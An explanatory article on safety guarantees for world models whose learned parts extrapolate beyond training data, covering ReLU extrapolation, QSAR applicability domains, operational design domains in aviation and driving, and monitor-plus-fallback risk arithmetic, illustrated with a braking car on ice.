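# Safety guarantees for world models whose learned parts may extrapolate beyond their training data

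## What a guarantee computed against a learned world model says

Engineers who verify software and control systems use "safety guarantee" to mean a bound on how often a system can do harm, backed by a derivation that others can check. For a program that sorts a list, they can derive such a bound from the program's text alone. For a car or a power-grid controller, the harm happens outside the software, so they also need a mathematical description of how the system's actions change its surroundings. This description is the world model, and the engineers check safety against it.

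People have written world models by hand for aircraft controllers and for parts of self-driving cars. Human behaviour, ecosystems and economies are too complicated to model by hand, so engineers fit parts of the model to data. These parts are called learned components and are most often neural networks. The guarantee then depends on how well the learned components predict, and neural networks can make wrong predictions with high confidence on inputs unlike their training data.

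*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods that combine a world model with a safety specification and a verifier. The specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier either proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model or bounds the probability that it does. In the paper's formal version, a policy π picks actions from past observations, and a world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, m). The verifier computes or estimates this number, with m as the only representation of the real world, and the system passes if the result falls in a permissible range.

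m can be written as a probabilistic program, which is ordinary code in which some lines draw random values. Such programs can mix hand-written code with learned components. A neural likelihood is a network that gives the probability of an observation for given values of the model's hidden quantities. A neural prior is a network that gives the probability of those hidden quantities before any observation. The verifier treats either one as a function with a definite output for every input, including inputs far from any training example. Any bound it derives therefore holds for the program, but applies to the road or the power grid only where the program is accurate.

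### A car that has never braked on ice

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). Its stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Instead of including this formula in the world model, the engineers train a network on measured stops from roads with μ between 0.4 and 0.9, where the true stopping distances range from about 13 m to about 29 m. The network returns a mean and a standard deviation for each value of μ, so it serves as a neural likelihood for the stopping distance, with friction as the hidden quantity. We assume that the car infers μ correctly, that the network fits the training roads almost perfectly, and that the scatter around its predictions is normal with a standard deviation of 1 m.

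The specification forbids hitting a stationary obstacle. The controller brakes when the gap to the obstacle shrinks to the predicted stopping distance plus 3.72 m. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 3.72 standard deviations once in 10,000 draws, so the verifier bounds the probability of a collision at 1 in 10,000 per stop. It can prove this bound for every μ from 0.05 to 1 because the network returns a mean and standard deviation for each value.

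Then the road freezes and μ falls to 0.1, where the car needs about 115 m to stop. Suppose the network extrapolates in a straight line from μ = 0.4, where the true curve has a slope of about −72 m per unit of friction. It then predicts 29 + 0.3 × 72, or about 50 m, and the predicted noise is still 1 m. The car starts to brake 54 m from the obstacle and hits it at about 11 m/s. The proof correctly showed that a collision had a probability of 1 in 10,000 inside the program, even though it was almost certain on the real road.

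A neural prior can hide the same failure. If a second network trained on the same roads gives ice a probability near zero, and the verifier averages over friction values, stops on ice barely affect the average, however long they take.

The training support is the set of inputs that the process generating the training data can produce; formally, it is the smallest closed set with probability one. For the car, it is the interval from 0.4 to 0.9. Extrapolation is prediction on inputs that the training data do not cover. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines the covered inputs as the support, and by that definition predicting on the icy road is clearly extrapolation. The choice of definition matters a good deal when inputs have many dimensions. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data, which is a weaker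 condition than extrapolation. For example, a wet month with an unusual number of roads at μ = 0.45 yields OOD inputs but no extrapolation. Ice is also an example of covariate shift, in which the inputs that occur change but the relation between input and output stays the same, whereas failing brakes would change that relation.

The 1 m of scatter is aleatoric uncertainty, randomness in the outcome that remains however much data the engineers collect. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it; what happens below μ = 0.4 is of this sort. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, separate the two with the law of total variance. For an outcome y at input x, training data D and model parameters θ,

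Var(y | x, D) = E[Var(y | x, θ)] + Var(E[y | x, θ]),

where the outer expectation and variance run over the values of θ that remain plausible given D. The first term is aleatoric and the second epistemic. The braking network has a single fitted θ, so its second term is zero everywhere, on ice as on dry asphalt. Haußmann and colleagues count doubt about a model's domain of validity as epistemic too, and they warn that whether an estimator reports more uncertainty after a shift depends on the method, because most methods are calibrated only for data from the original distribution.

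Sometimes modellers cannot justify a single probability. They call this Knightian uncertainty and express it as a set of possible models or probabilities, which is why the world model of Dalrymple and colleagues returns a set of distributions. For the icy road, the set might include every stopping distance from 50 m to 150 m, and the verifier would have to check the controller against each.

### Why the prediction runs on in a straight line

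The most common kind of network produces roughly this straight line. It is built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise affine, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many regions and applies one linear formula, plus a constant, in each. With a single input and one hidden layer, each unit adds at most one breakpoint where the slope can change. Training places breakpoints where the data curve, and the slope is constant beyond the last one.

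*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of a network that learns x² on the interval from −3 to 3. Near x = 3 the curve has a slope of about 6, so the network continues along roughly 6x − 9. At x = 6 this gives 27 instead of the true value of 36, and the error grows without limit as x increases. More data from the same interval does not help. Raising the number of training points from 5 to 150 for a network of twelve units reduced the error inside the interval from 0.399 to 0.052 and increased the number of usable breakpoints from ten to twelve. The extra data mainly improved the placement of breakpoints within the interval.

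Xu and colleagues found that trained ReLU networks become linear almost immediately outside the training range, where straight lines fitted to the predictions had an R² above 0.99. Such networks can extrapolate linear targets if the training data cover enough directions, but they failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. The theorem in that work concerns very wide networks and points far from the origin. It does not cover the car, which in raw units moves towards the origin, and *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) treats extrapolation at the origin as a separate problem. The 50 m figure therefore rests on the simpler geometric fact and on the assumption that no breakpoint lies between 0.1 and 0.4.

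Classifiers have a related fault. A ReLU classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. With two classes, the leading one gets probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the gap between the scores. Far enough out in any direction, the network stays within one linear region, so d normally grows in proportion to distance and the probability tends to 1. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for almost every direction, under a mild condition on the weights. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, only moves the effect further out. A road-surface classifier with the classes "dry" and "wet" would return one of them with near certainty on a sufficiently strange input. The theorem applies only when inputs can grow without bound,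 so it does not directly cover images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. It also does not hold for every architecture. The paper shows that radial basis function networks, which sum bumps centred on the training points, give all classes nearly equal probability far from the data.

Later work has also narrowed the conditions under which ReLU networks are expected to diverge. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single normalisation layer keeps the output of an infinitely wide network bounded, however distant the input. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data, and that this constant is often close to the best guess that ignores the input. Rocha and colleagues accept this result and restrict their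 claim of divergence to regression networks with unbounded output and no normalisation. The constant would be worse for the car. If the friction coefficients of the training roads are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.9, the best constant under squared error is the average stopping distance, about 19 m, which looks ordinary but is a sixth of the distance needed on ice.

All these cases share a limit that no architecture removes. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) states that, for any finite training window, infinitely many processes agree inside the window to any chosen tolerance and disagree arbitrarily outside it. Identifying the right continuation therefore takes more than data from stops on dry and wet roads. It also takes something like knowledge of the formula.

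### What the framework asks of a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many machine-learning methods are prone to being "confidently incorrect in novel situations". They write that developers should assume the distribution of inputs will shift, partly because powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations. They therefore say that the domain of applicability of each piece of the world model, and the epistemic uncertainty about it, "must be represented and taken into account", and that the world model, or its relevant aspects, should be open to audit or run-time monitoring.

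How suitable a world model is for this depends on how it was built. The paper ranks the ways of building one by how much safety each would give if it worked. The right-hand column below applies the ranking to the car.

| Level | World model | For the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the code | A driving policy learned from recordings |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The stopping-distance network |
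| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested for whether it gives enough credence to human-made ones | A generator that must give v²/(2μg) a fair probability |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that experts have fully audited | Brake engineers check every equation |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law | A proof linking the braking model to mechanics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Safety whatever the stopping distance, which a moving car cannot offer |

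One system can mix levels. Replacing the network with the formula would move the braking model well up the table, but learned components are usually used where nobody has a formula. For models learned from data, the proposed solution in theory is Bayesian induction, which keeps a distribution over many candidate models.

They also suggest including the model's limits in the guarantee. A proof that rests on current physics, they argue, deserves confidence if the specification also requires the system to stay where current physics is known to be accurate. The result is a conditional guarantee, a safety bound that holds only while the system stays in a stated region. For the car, the guarantee would be at most 1 collision in 10,000 stops while μ is at least 0.4. Different fields use different names for the region. The applicability domain of an empirical model is the declared range of inputs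 for which its users consider its predictions reliable. An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions for which engineers designed a system or its learned component.

A conditional guarantee is useful only if something detects when its condition fails. A runtime monitor does this by checking, during operation, whether the system is still in the region the guarantee covers. In the paper's driving example, monitors check the assumptions about the ODD and hand over to a backup system when these fail. Because switching off the controller of a moving car is dangerous, the backup has to bring the car to a safe state, under a smaller specification and weaker assumptions about the road. This works only if the monitor can recognise the failure in time. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, observes that current world models often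 do not include operating assumptions and uncertainty bounds, so the monitor may have little to compare its readings with.

Safeguarded AI, the largest public effort to build such systems, has changed course. The £59 million programme, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out in 2024 to show AI working under mathematical guarantees in business-critical and safety-critical settings. In November 2025, its then director David Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had stopped the strand meant to develop specialised machine learning because he now expected frontier models to gain many of the needed abilities anyway. The agency moved that strand's £18 million to general tools for modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's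 *Safeguarded AI* page. This change probably makes extrapolation less pressing for the programme in the short run, because people can write down much of what software has to handle.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann still wants a modelling framework that holds both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and still includes controllers for physical systems among the later targets. She describes runtime monitoring as defence in depth, with software that checks whether incoming observations are consistent with the mathematical model of the environment and alerts people to possible safety-relevant anomalies. For automated control, she envisages a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. The certificate would cover the behaviour of all three together, so someone would also have to prove that the monitor is reliable.

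Engineers could try to limit a guarantee to the region where the world model's learned parts were trained. They could define that region in advance from the training data and claim nothing outside it, or detect its boundary during operation, using a model that estimates its own uncertainty or a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. Some researchers would rather keep the guarantee everywhere and loosen its bound where data are missing. On ice, the car's bound would then be too loose to justify driving at 15 m/s. Sceptics reply that no system can reliably detect when it is outside its training data, and that no one should rely on a guarantee that depends on such detection.

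## Applicability domains in chemistry and engineering, where the region is declared in advance

Chemical regulators have worked with regions declared in advance for more than twenty years. These regions apply to quantitative structure–activity relationships (QSARs), models that predict a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity or solubility in water, from its structure. A modeller turns each molecule into a list of numbers called descriptors, such as its weight or number of chlorine atoms, and fits a regression, random forest or neural network to chemicals that laboratories have already tested. The fitted model returns a value for any structure a user enters, including structures unlike anything in the training set.

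In November 2004 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of industrialised countries, agreed on five principles for such models. As the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) restates them, a model offered to a regulator should come with:

1. a defined endpoint, meaning the property it predicts and how laboratories measure it;
2. an unambiguous algorithm, so that others can reproduce the predictions;
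3. a clearly stated applicability domain;
4. suitable statistics on how well it fits its training data, how stable it is and how well it predicts new chemicals;
5. where possible, an explanation of the chemical or biological mechanism behind its predictions.

The third principle began to matter in practice when the EU's chemicals law, REACH, came into force in 2007. Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues explain in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (2012) that the law allows QSAR predictions where experimental data are insufficient, if whoever submits them can justify the model's validity.

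The best argument for declaring the region in advance is that outsiders can check it. The developer draws the boundary from the training data, before anyone knows which chemical a company will submit or which answer would suit it. An assessor can then determine whether a chemical lies inside the boundary without relying on a confidence score from the model. The braking network's output gave no warning on ice, but a simple check that μ was at least 0.4 would have given one. A declared region also makes clear which inputs the accuracy figures cover. The OECD wants developers to measure performance inside the declared domain. It notes that they can generally get better figures by narrowing the domain, but the regulator sees both the figures and the domain they apply to.

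### Valid models and acceptable predictions

Over two decades of use, regulators learned that a valid model can still produce a prediction they should reject. More than 40 experts, led by Italy's national health institute and the European Chemicals Agency, therefore wrote four further principles that apply to each prediction. The input must be correct, the substance must lie within the domain, the prediction must be reliable, and the outcome must be fit for the regulatory purpose. A prediction can meet the first three principles and still fail the fourth. For example, if a rule depends on whether a substance's solubility is above or below 0.10 mg/L, a highly uncertain prediction of 0.09 mg/L cannot establish which side of the threshold the substance is on.

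The OECD advises assessors not to consider a prediction further when the substance is clearly outside the domain, unless there is a valid justification, for example that no experimental test is technically possible and the regulator still needs a number. A developer may define the domain by both ranges of physical properties and chemical classes. A substance from another class is then outside the domain even if all its properties fall within the ranges.

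For a substance that is near the boundary or whose position is unclear, the decision depends on the reliability assessment. Assessors look at how well the model predicted similar substances, preferably ones not in its training set, and at whether the training data are sparse in that region. They also compare the prediction with what chemists know about the mechanism. They take particular care with models that search for structural alerts (fragments associated with harm). A prediction of "no effect" from such a model may mean only that a fragment never occurred in the training data, much as a neural prior trained on dry and wet roads gives ice a probability near zero.

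The boundary can also move after the developer has declared it. A substance may be outside the domain only because nobody had tested similar substances when the model was built. If laboratories later test some of them and the model predicts the results well, its prediction for the original substance becomes more reliable.

### How to draw the boundary

The OECD lets the developer choose the method. The simplest one records the smallest and largest training value of each descriptor and accepts an item if all its values fall between them. For the car, this gives the interval from 0.4 to 0.9. With several descriptors, the region becomes a box that can have empty corners. If the engineers had also recorded speed, and the drivers had slowed down on wet roads, the box would include fast stops on wet roads even though nobody had made one. The convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains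 all the training points, would exclude that corner. However, it becomes hard to compute as the number of descriptors grows, and its geometry causes other problems in high dimensions. It also includes holes in the data, such as the empty middle when the training points form a circle.

A second method uses leverage, which comes from linear regression. For an item with descriptor vector x, and a matrix X that holds one row of descriptors per training item, the leverage is

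h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

If the linear model is correct and its noise has variance σ², the variance of the fitted value at x is σ²h. Leverage therefore measures the epistemic part of the uncertainty, which depends on how loosely the training data determine the prediction at x. The leverages of the n training chemicals add up to the number of fitted coefficients, which is p + 1 for a model with p descriptors and an intercept, so the average leverage is (p + 1)/n. Modellers usually set the warning value at three times the average, 3(p + 1)/n, and treat any chemical with a higher leverage as outside the domain. For 4 descriptors and 50 training chemicals, the warning value is 3 × 5/50 = 0.30.

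When the car's training roads have friction coefficients spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.9, the rule accepts every coefficient from about 0.33 to 0.97, however many stops the engineers measured. This range excludes ice but includes roads slightly more slippery than any in the data, which is enough to break the guarantee. At μ = 0.33, the network's straight-line extrapolation underestimates the true stopping distance by about 1 m. The safety margin shrinks from 3.72 m to about 2.66 m, and the probability of a collision rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 40 in 10,000.

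Neither ranges nor leverage can detect a gap inside the data. If the engineers had tested only wet roads with μ between 0.4 and 0.5 and dry roads between 0.7 and 0.9, a road at 0.6 would pass both checks. A nearest-neighbour method would flag it. The modeller computes the average distance from the new item to its k closest training items, often with k = 5, and compares it with a threshold. A common threshold is the 95th percentile of the same average among the training items, so about one in twenty of them fall outside. The modeller also has to choose a distance measure. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, city-block distance adds up the differences along each axis, and Mahalanobis distance accounts for correlations between descriptors.

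Kernel density estimation goes a step further and takes account of how crowded each region is. The modeller places a small bump on every training item and adds the bumps together, so that the total is high where data are plentiful. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, turn this total into a dissimilarity score,

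d = 1 − KDE(x) / max KDE(a),

where the maximum runs over all training items a. The score is 0 at the most crowded point and 1 where no bump reaches, because they use a bump (the Epanechnikov kernel) that falls to exactly zero at a fixed width. An item counts as inside if d is below a cutoff. The resulting region can consist of separate pieces of any shape, and an item close to a single stray training point scores worse than one surrounded by many.

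### The same chemicals under different rules

Sahigara and colleagues applied these methods to the same two models, so any difference in the results came from the domain rule. Both models are neural networks that use five descriptors to predict how strongly a chemical accumulates in living organisms. The developers had trained them on 378 chemicals and held out 95 for testing. Sahigara and colleagues added 108 chemicals from another source, which were less like the training set. The table gives their results for the first model on these 108. Q² measures accuracy on the chemicals each rule placed inside the domain, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the training average. The last column shows how much larger the typical error was outside the domain than inside it, in log10 units of the accumulation factor.

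| Rule | Chemicals outside, of 108 | Q² inside | Extra error outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No domain | 0 | 0.616 | – |
| Descriptor ranges | 2 | 0.678 | 1.798 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the centre | 5 | 0.624 | 0.162 |
| Five nearest neighbours, Euclidean | 13 | 0.745 | 1.342 |
| Convex hull | 31 | 0.721 | 0.368 |
| Kernel density | 46 | 0.766 | 0.374 |

All the rules improved accuracy on this set, but they excluded very different shares of the chemicals. Kernel density gave the best Q² and excluded 43%. The five-nearest-neighbour rule came close while excluding 12%. Within a single method, the result also depends heavily on the threshold, and Sahigara and colleagues found no strict rules in the literature for choosing one. With Euclidean distance from the centre of the training set, changing only the threshold increased the number of excluded chemicals from 1 to 36.

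The rules also rejected some good predictions and accepted some bad ones. Several rules correctly excluded three chemicals whose accumulation the model had badly underestimated, but five rules also excluded a chemical that the model had predicted well. On the original 95 test chemicals, the first model was more accurate on the chemicals that the convex hull and Mahalanobis rules rejected than on those they accepted. The Mahalanobis rule rejected only six chemicals, so a couple of lucky predictions could explain its result. The convex hull rejected 22, and the small difference in accuracy there gives no sign that it was removing the bad predictions.

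Membership in a domain may be a weak guide to accuracy, as a more recent case shows. Hou, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Prediction of Transthyretin Binding for Thyroid Hormone Transport Disruption*, modelled how strongly chemicals bind to a protein that carries thyroid hormone in the blood. With 25 descriptors and 1,001 training chemicals, their warning leverage is 0.078. By this rule, 96.0% of the 299 validation chemicals were inside the domain. Yet their best model explained 89% of the variance in the training data and only 55% in the validation set. About twelve validation chemicals were outside the domain, probably too few to explain most of that drop. Overfitting and measurement noise are more plausible causes, and leverage detects neither. The best model was also a set of boosted decision trees, for which σ²h is no longer the variance of the prediction, so leverage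 measures only how unusual a chemical's descriptors are.

### Error and calibration at increasing distance

For a distance-based domain to be useful, predictions should get worse as distance grows. Schultz and colleagues tested this on five data sets: diffusion in metals, the strength of steels, the embrittlement of irradiated steel, the critical temperatures of superconductors, and one synthetic function. They fitted four types of model to each data set, giving 20 combinations. They then clustered the data and left out whole clusters at a time to obtain test items increasingly unlike the training data.

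Whether an item is inside a domain has no objective answer, so they defined the correct answer by the model's performance. In one test, an item counted as inside if the model's error on it was smaller than the average error of a baseline that always predicts the mean. The score d separated these items from the rest fairly well, with an F1 score above 0.7 in 18 of the 20 combinations. F1 combines the share of accepted items that belong inside with the share of inside items that are accepted. The error on a single item is partly luck, so they also sorted the items into ten bins by distance and compared average errors. The separation was then perfect in 16 combinations, and F1 was above 0.7 in the other four.

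They tested the models' error bars in a similar way. If error bars are well calibrated, the true errors divided by the predicted ones follow a standard normal distribution, and the area between the observed and ideal curves measures the miscalibration. This area also generally grew with distance, but d predicted it less well, with F1 above 0.7 in only 11 of 20 combinations. Some bins had small errors but poor error bars. A domain drawn around accurate predictions may therefore contain places where the reported uncertainty is wrong, and a verifier that computes a collision probability needs both the predictions and their uncertainties to be right.

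Schultz and colleagues caution that they chose the cutoff for d to maximise F1 on the same held-out data that they scored, which can overfit, and they attribute the perfect scores partly to the binning. Beating the mean is also far too low a standard for safety. For the car, stopping distances on the training roads differ from their mean by about 3.7 m on average. A prediction 3 m too short would therefore count as inside the domain, although the car would hit the obstacle in roughly one stop out of four. When Schultz and colleagues tightened the permitted error on the synthetic data to a quarter of its original value, 97% of accepted items still belonged inside the domain. At a hundredth of the original value, the share fell to 19%. Distance from the data separated useful predictions from useless ones well but could not pick out the very accurate ones.

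A strict cutoff can also reject most of the usable cases. In the diffusion data, Schultz and colleagues looked for a cutoff at which 95% of accepted materials came from the right chemical families. They found one at d = 0.45, but it accepted only 20% of the materials from those families.

The method has been shown to work only for tables of numbers. It performed best with 25 or 50 features and somewhat worse with more, and Schultz and colleagues advise selecting a modest number. They suggest that the internal representations of a deep network could serve as features for images or text, but they did not test this. This gap matters more for a car's world model than for a model of alloys, because many of the world model's learned components would take camera images as input.

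### How often developers declare a domain

After twenty years of guidance, many developers still don't define an applicability domain. Evangelista and Papa (2025) reviewed 86 quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models for predicting thyroid hormone disruption, all published between 2010 and 2024. For 32 of them, about 37%, the developers had not explicitly defined any domain, which the reviewers call alarming. The omission is less serious in some of these cases. Some models covered a single family of closely related pollutants, which implicitly limits their use, and the developers of another nine compared their training chemicals with known sets of pesticides, cosmetics and drugs after the fact. Developers who did define a domain most often used leverage.

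Materials science has no equivalent of the OECD principles, and declaring a model's domain seems even rarer there. In *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance, and Persistent Online Access*, Jacobs, Schultz and colleagues (2024) released models for 33 properties, each with calibrated error bars and a density-based domain check. In their experience, few models in the field have reliable versions of either, which they attribute to the lack of a standard method.

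### Validation domain and application domain

Engineers who simulate physical systems also distinguish between a simulation's validation domain and its application domain. The validation domain is the set of conditions covered by the experiments used to check the simulation. The application domain is the set of conditions in which someone intends to use it. If the application domain lies within the validation domain, engineers can estimate the simulation's error by interpolating between measured errors. Otherwise they have to extrapolate the error as well as the prediction, and they have no measurements to check the result against.

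Nuclear safety analysts have long had to work this way because they cannot melt the core of a full-size power reactor to test a computer code for accidents. They run experiments on single components and scaled-down plants, then argue from physics that the same processes dominate at full size. Such an argument may be wrong, but reviewers can examine it step by step. Analysts can make the argument because the code contains equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, which hold at both scales.

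A hand-written braking model has a similar advantage. Engineers who validated v²/(2μg) on dry and wet roads would have a physical reason to expect roughly the right stopping distance on ice. They would have no such reason with the network trained on the same stops, so its validation domain is much closer to a hard limit, unless the developers build some of the physics into the network or test it beyond that domain.

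An application domain can also change over time. The embrittlement data concern the temperature at which irradiated steel turns from ductile to brittle. Jacobs and colleagues list the total radiation dose among the inputs that govern this temperature in reactor vessels, and the dose increases for as long as the reactor runs. A model that covered a vessel when the plant opened may therefore no longer cover it decades later, even if the design is the same.

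### What practitioners reply

Practitioners know about these faults but do not think they invalidate the idea. The domain is a first filter that removes the cases where nobody has grounds for a prediction and leaves the rest for closer study. It was never meant to certify that a prediction is accurate. Under the OECD framework, a prediction for a substance inside the domain must still pass the reliability assessment, which may tell assessors more than the domain does if they do it thoroughly.

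Disagreement between methods is also less damaging on this view, because it helps an assessor judge how far to trust a prediction. Nine of the rules rejected one of the 108 added chemicals, and an assessor has more reason to distrust that prediction than one that only the convex hull rejects. Sahigara and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the results of all available methods before assessing a new set of compounds. The OECD declines to set thresholds, partly because scientists have not agreed on them and partly because the right value depends on the purpose. A regulator screening a database to decide what to test next can tolerate more errors than one ruling on a single substance.

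This works well for chemicals, where an expert can study one prediction at length and order a laboratory test if doubts remain. The OECD expects the reliability assessment to be the most complex part of the work and says it requires expert judgment. A car has only a fraction of a second to respond, so no expert can review each stop. Its developers would have to do that work beforehand and turn the result into a boundary that software can check. The boundary would have to be far enough inside the data that errors near the edge do not use up the safety margin. For the braking network, the guarantee could start at μ = 0.45 even though the data start at 0.4. The developers would also need measured errors across the whole region, since the chemical cases give no reason to assume that everything inside it is accurate.

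## Guarantees tied to a certified operating domain in aviation and driving

For vehicles, safety engineers build such a boundary into the guarantee. They specify an operating domain D, prove that the system is safe inside it, and add a monitor that hands control to a simpler fallback when the vehicle leaves D. For the braking car, D could be all roads with a friction coefficient μ of at least 0.45, and the fallback could be a hand-written rule that slows the car to a crawl and pulls it over.

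### The arithmetic of leaving the domain

A trip either stays inside D or leaves it at some point, so the probability of harm is the sum of the probabilities for these two kinds of trip. If we count every trip that leaves D as harmful, we get an upper bound:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm without leaving D) + P(leaving D).

If the world model is accurate inside D, a proof that uses the model can give the probability that harm occurs before the vehicle leaves D, because until then the model and the real road produce the same events with the same probabilities. This part of the bound holds even if the model is badly wrong about conditions outside D, such as ice.

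Suppose the verified probability of harm without leaving the operating domain D is 1 in 10,000 per trip, and one trip in 100 leaves D. If every exit counts as an accident, the total probability of harm is 0.0001 + 0.01, or 1.01%, and exits account for 99% of it. A proof that lowered the first probability tenfold would reduce the total only to 1.001%. Counting every exit as an accident is too pessimistic for most vehicles, but it is nearly accurate for the braking car on ice.

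A monitor and a fallback reduce the part that comes from leaving. If the monitor misses a share m of exits, and the fallback fails in a share f of the exits that the monitor catches, then

P(harm) ≤ P(harm without leaving D) + P(leaving D) × [m + (1 − m)f].

With m = 5% and f = 1%, the bracket is 0.0595 and the total falls to about 7 in 10,000. Missed exits account for 5 of those 7. An exit that the monitor catches too late also counts as missed, because on ice, for example, an alarm is of little use once the car has started to brake for the obstacle.

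This formula leaves out false alarms, which trigger the fallback while the vehicle is still inside D. They delay passengers and can cause accidents, because pulling over on a busy road or breaking off a landing is risky. Suppose the monitor raises a false alarm on 5% of the trips that stay inside D, and the fallback also fails 1% of the time inside D. False alarms then add about 5 accidents per 10,000 trips, as many as missed exits do. About five out of six alarms would be false, so a driver or remote operator might learn to ignore them.

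The table shows the expected upper limit on harmful trips per 10,000. In the last column, the engineers have made the monitor more sensitive, so it misses only 1% of exits but raises false alarms on 20% of trips inside D.

| Source of harm | No monitor | Monitor without false alarms | 5% false alarms | More sensitive monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside D, controller in charge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
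| Exits without a timely alarm | 100 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Fallback fails after an exit | – | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Fallback fails after a false alarm | – | 0 | 4.95 | 19.8 |
| Total | 101 | 6.95 | 11.9 | 22.8 |

On these numbers, the more sensitive monitor nearly doubles the risk. The result reverses if the fallback is safer under ordinary conditions. If the fallback fails after only 0.1% of false alarms, the total is about 7.4 with the original monitor and 5.0 with the more sensitive one. Engineers therefore need to know how dangerous the fallback is before they choose the alarm threshold.

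They also have to measure m and f on actual exits, because the conditions that take a vehicle out of its domain, such as fog, can impair the monitor and the fallback at the same time. If the fallback fails 1% of the time in ordinary tests but 20% of the time after exits, the total without false alarms rises from 7 to 25 in 10,000.

### Two domains for one aircraft

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, has detailed guidance on how developers should specify an operating region. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning distinguishes the operational domain (OD) from the operational design domain (ODD). The OD covers the conditions in which the whole system should work, such as the weather and altitudes for a landing aid. The ODD applies only to the learned component and is more detailed. It can include the brightness of a camera image or the blur from vibration.

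The ODD can be narrower than the OD. For example, a landing aid might have to work in light rain even though its developers trained the vision network only for dry weather. In light rain, the aircraft is inside its OD but the network is outside its ODD, so another part of the system has to take over from the network. Because this will happen in normal operation, the fallback must be good enough for regular use.

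EASA also lets the range of one parameter depend on the value of another, which can exclude the empty corners of a box formed by independent ranges. Its definition of the ODD includes each parameter's distribution as well as its range. The distribution matters when a performance figure is an average. Suppose a component fails once in 1,000 uses near the edge of its ODD and once in 100,000 elsewhere. If a tenth of its uses are near the edge, it fails about 1 time in 10,000. If half of them are, it fails about 5 times in 10,000, even though every input is within range.

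EASA says developers should show that their data are complete and representative. To check completeness, they can divide the operational design domain into small boxes and count the examples in each. Six parameters with ten intervals each already produce a million boxes. To check representativeness, they can use standard statistical tests to compare each parameter's distribution with the one expected in operation. These methods suit parameters such as altitude or time of day but are insufficient for images, because nobody can list every possible background. EASA expects most assessments of completeness to require extensive expert judgment.

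EASA also wants developers to provide quantified generalisation bounds, which limit the difference between a model's error during development and its expected error in operation. EASA's definition of generalisation assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, so the bounds give no assurance about how the braking car will perform on ice.

The concept paper also covers surrogate models, which are learned models that replace slow physics simulations. Developers can generate training data for any conditions they choose, including those near the edge of the flight envelope, where test flights would be dangerous. This removes much of the data shortage, but the surrogate inherits the simulation's errors and adds its own. EASA therefore asks developers to document the simulation's accuracy and to identify and mitigate the uncertainty that the surrogate adds.

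During operation, the system should monitor whether its inputs are inside the operational design domain, whether its outputs are within the expected performance limits, and whether its confidence in those outputs is high enough. It should also record the results. A single reading can show that a parameter is out of range, but a change in distribution shows up only over many readings. EASA's guidance applies to models that developers freeze before approval and does not accept models that keep learning in flight.

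### Conditions that nobody listed

A monitor can check only the parameters its designers chose. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) sort the data that a learned component may meet by how they relate to its ODD. They note that the ODD idea came from the car industry, where developers usually build the domain from driving scenarios. They start instead from parameters that describe the environment, the aircraft's operation and its state of repair. The table applies their categories to the braking car, whose ODD covers μ from 0.45 to 0.9 and speeds up to 15 m/s.

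| Category | Meaning | For the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | In the interior of the ODD | μ = 0.7 at 10 m/s |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its limit | μ = 0.45 at 10 m/s |
| Feasible corner case | At a corner that belongs to the ODD | μ = 0.45 at 15 m/s |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | μ = 0.1 |
| Inlier | Inside the ODD only because of a data error | An icy stop recorded as μ = 0.7 |
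| Novelty | Inside the listed ranges, but outside the ODD if it had included a missing parameter | A steep descent |

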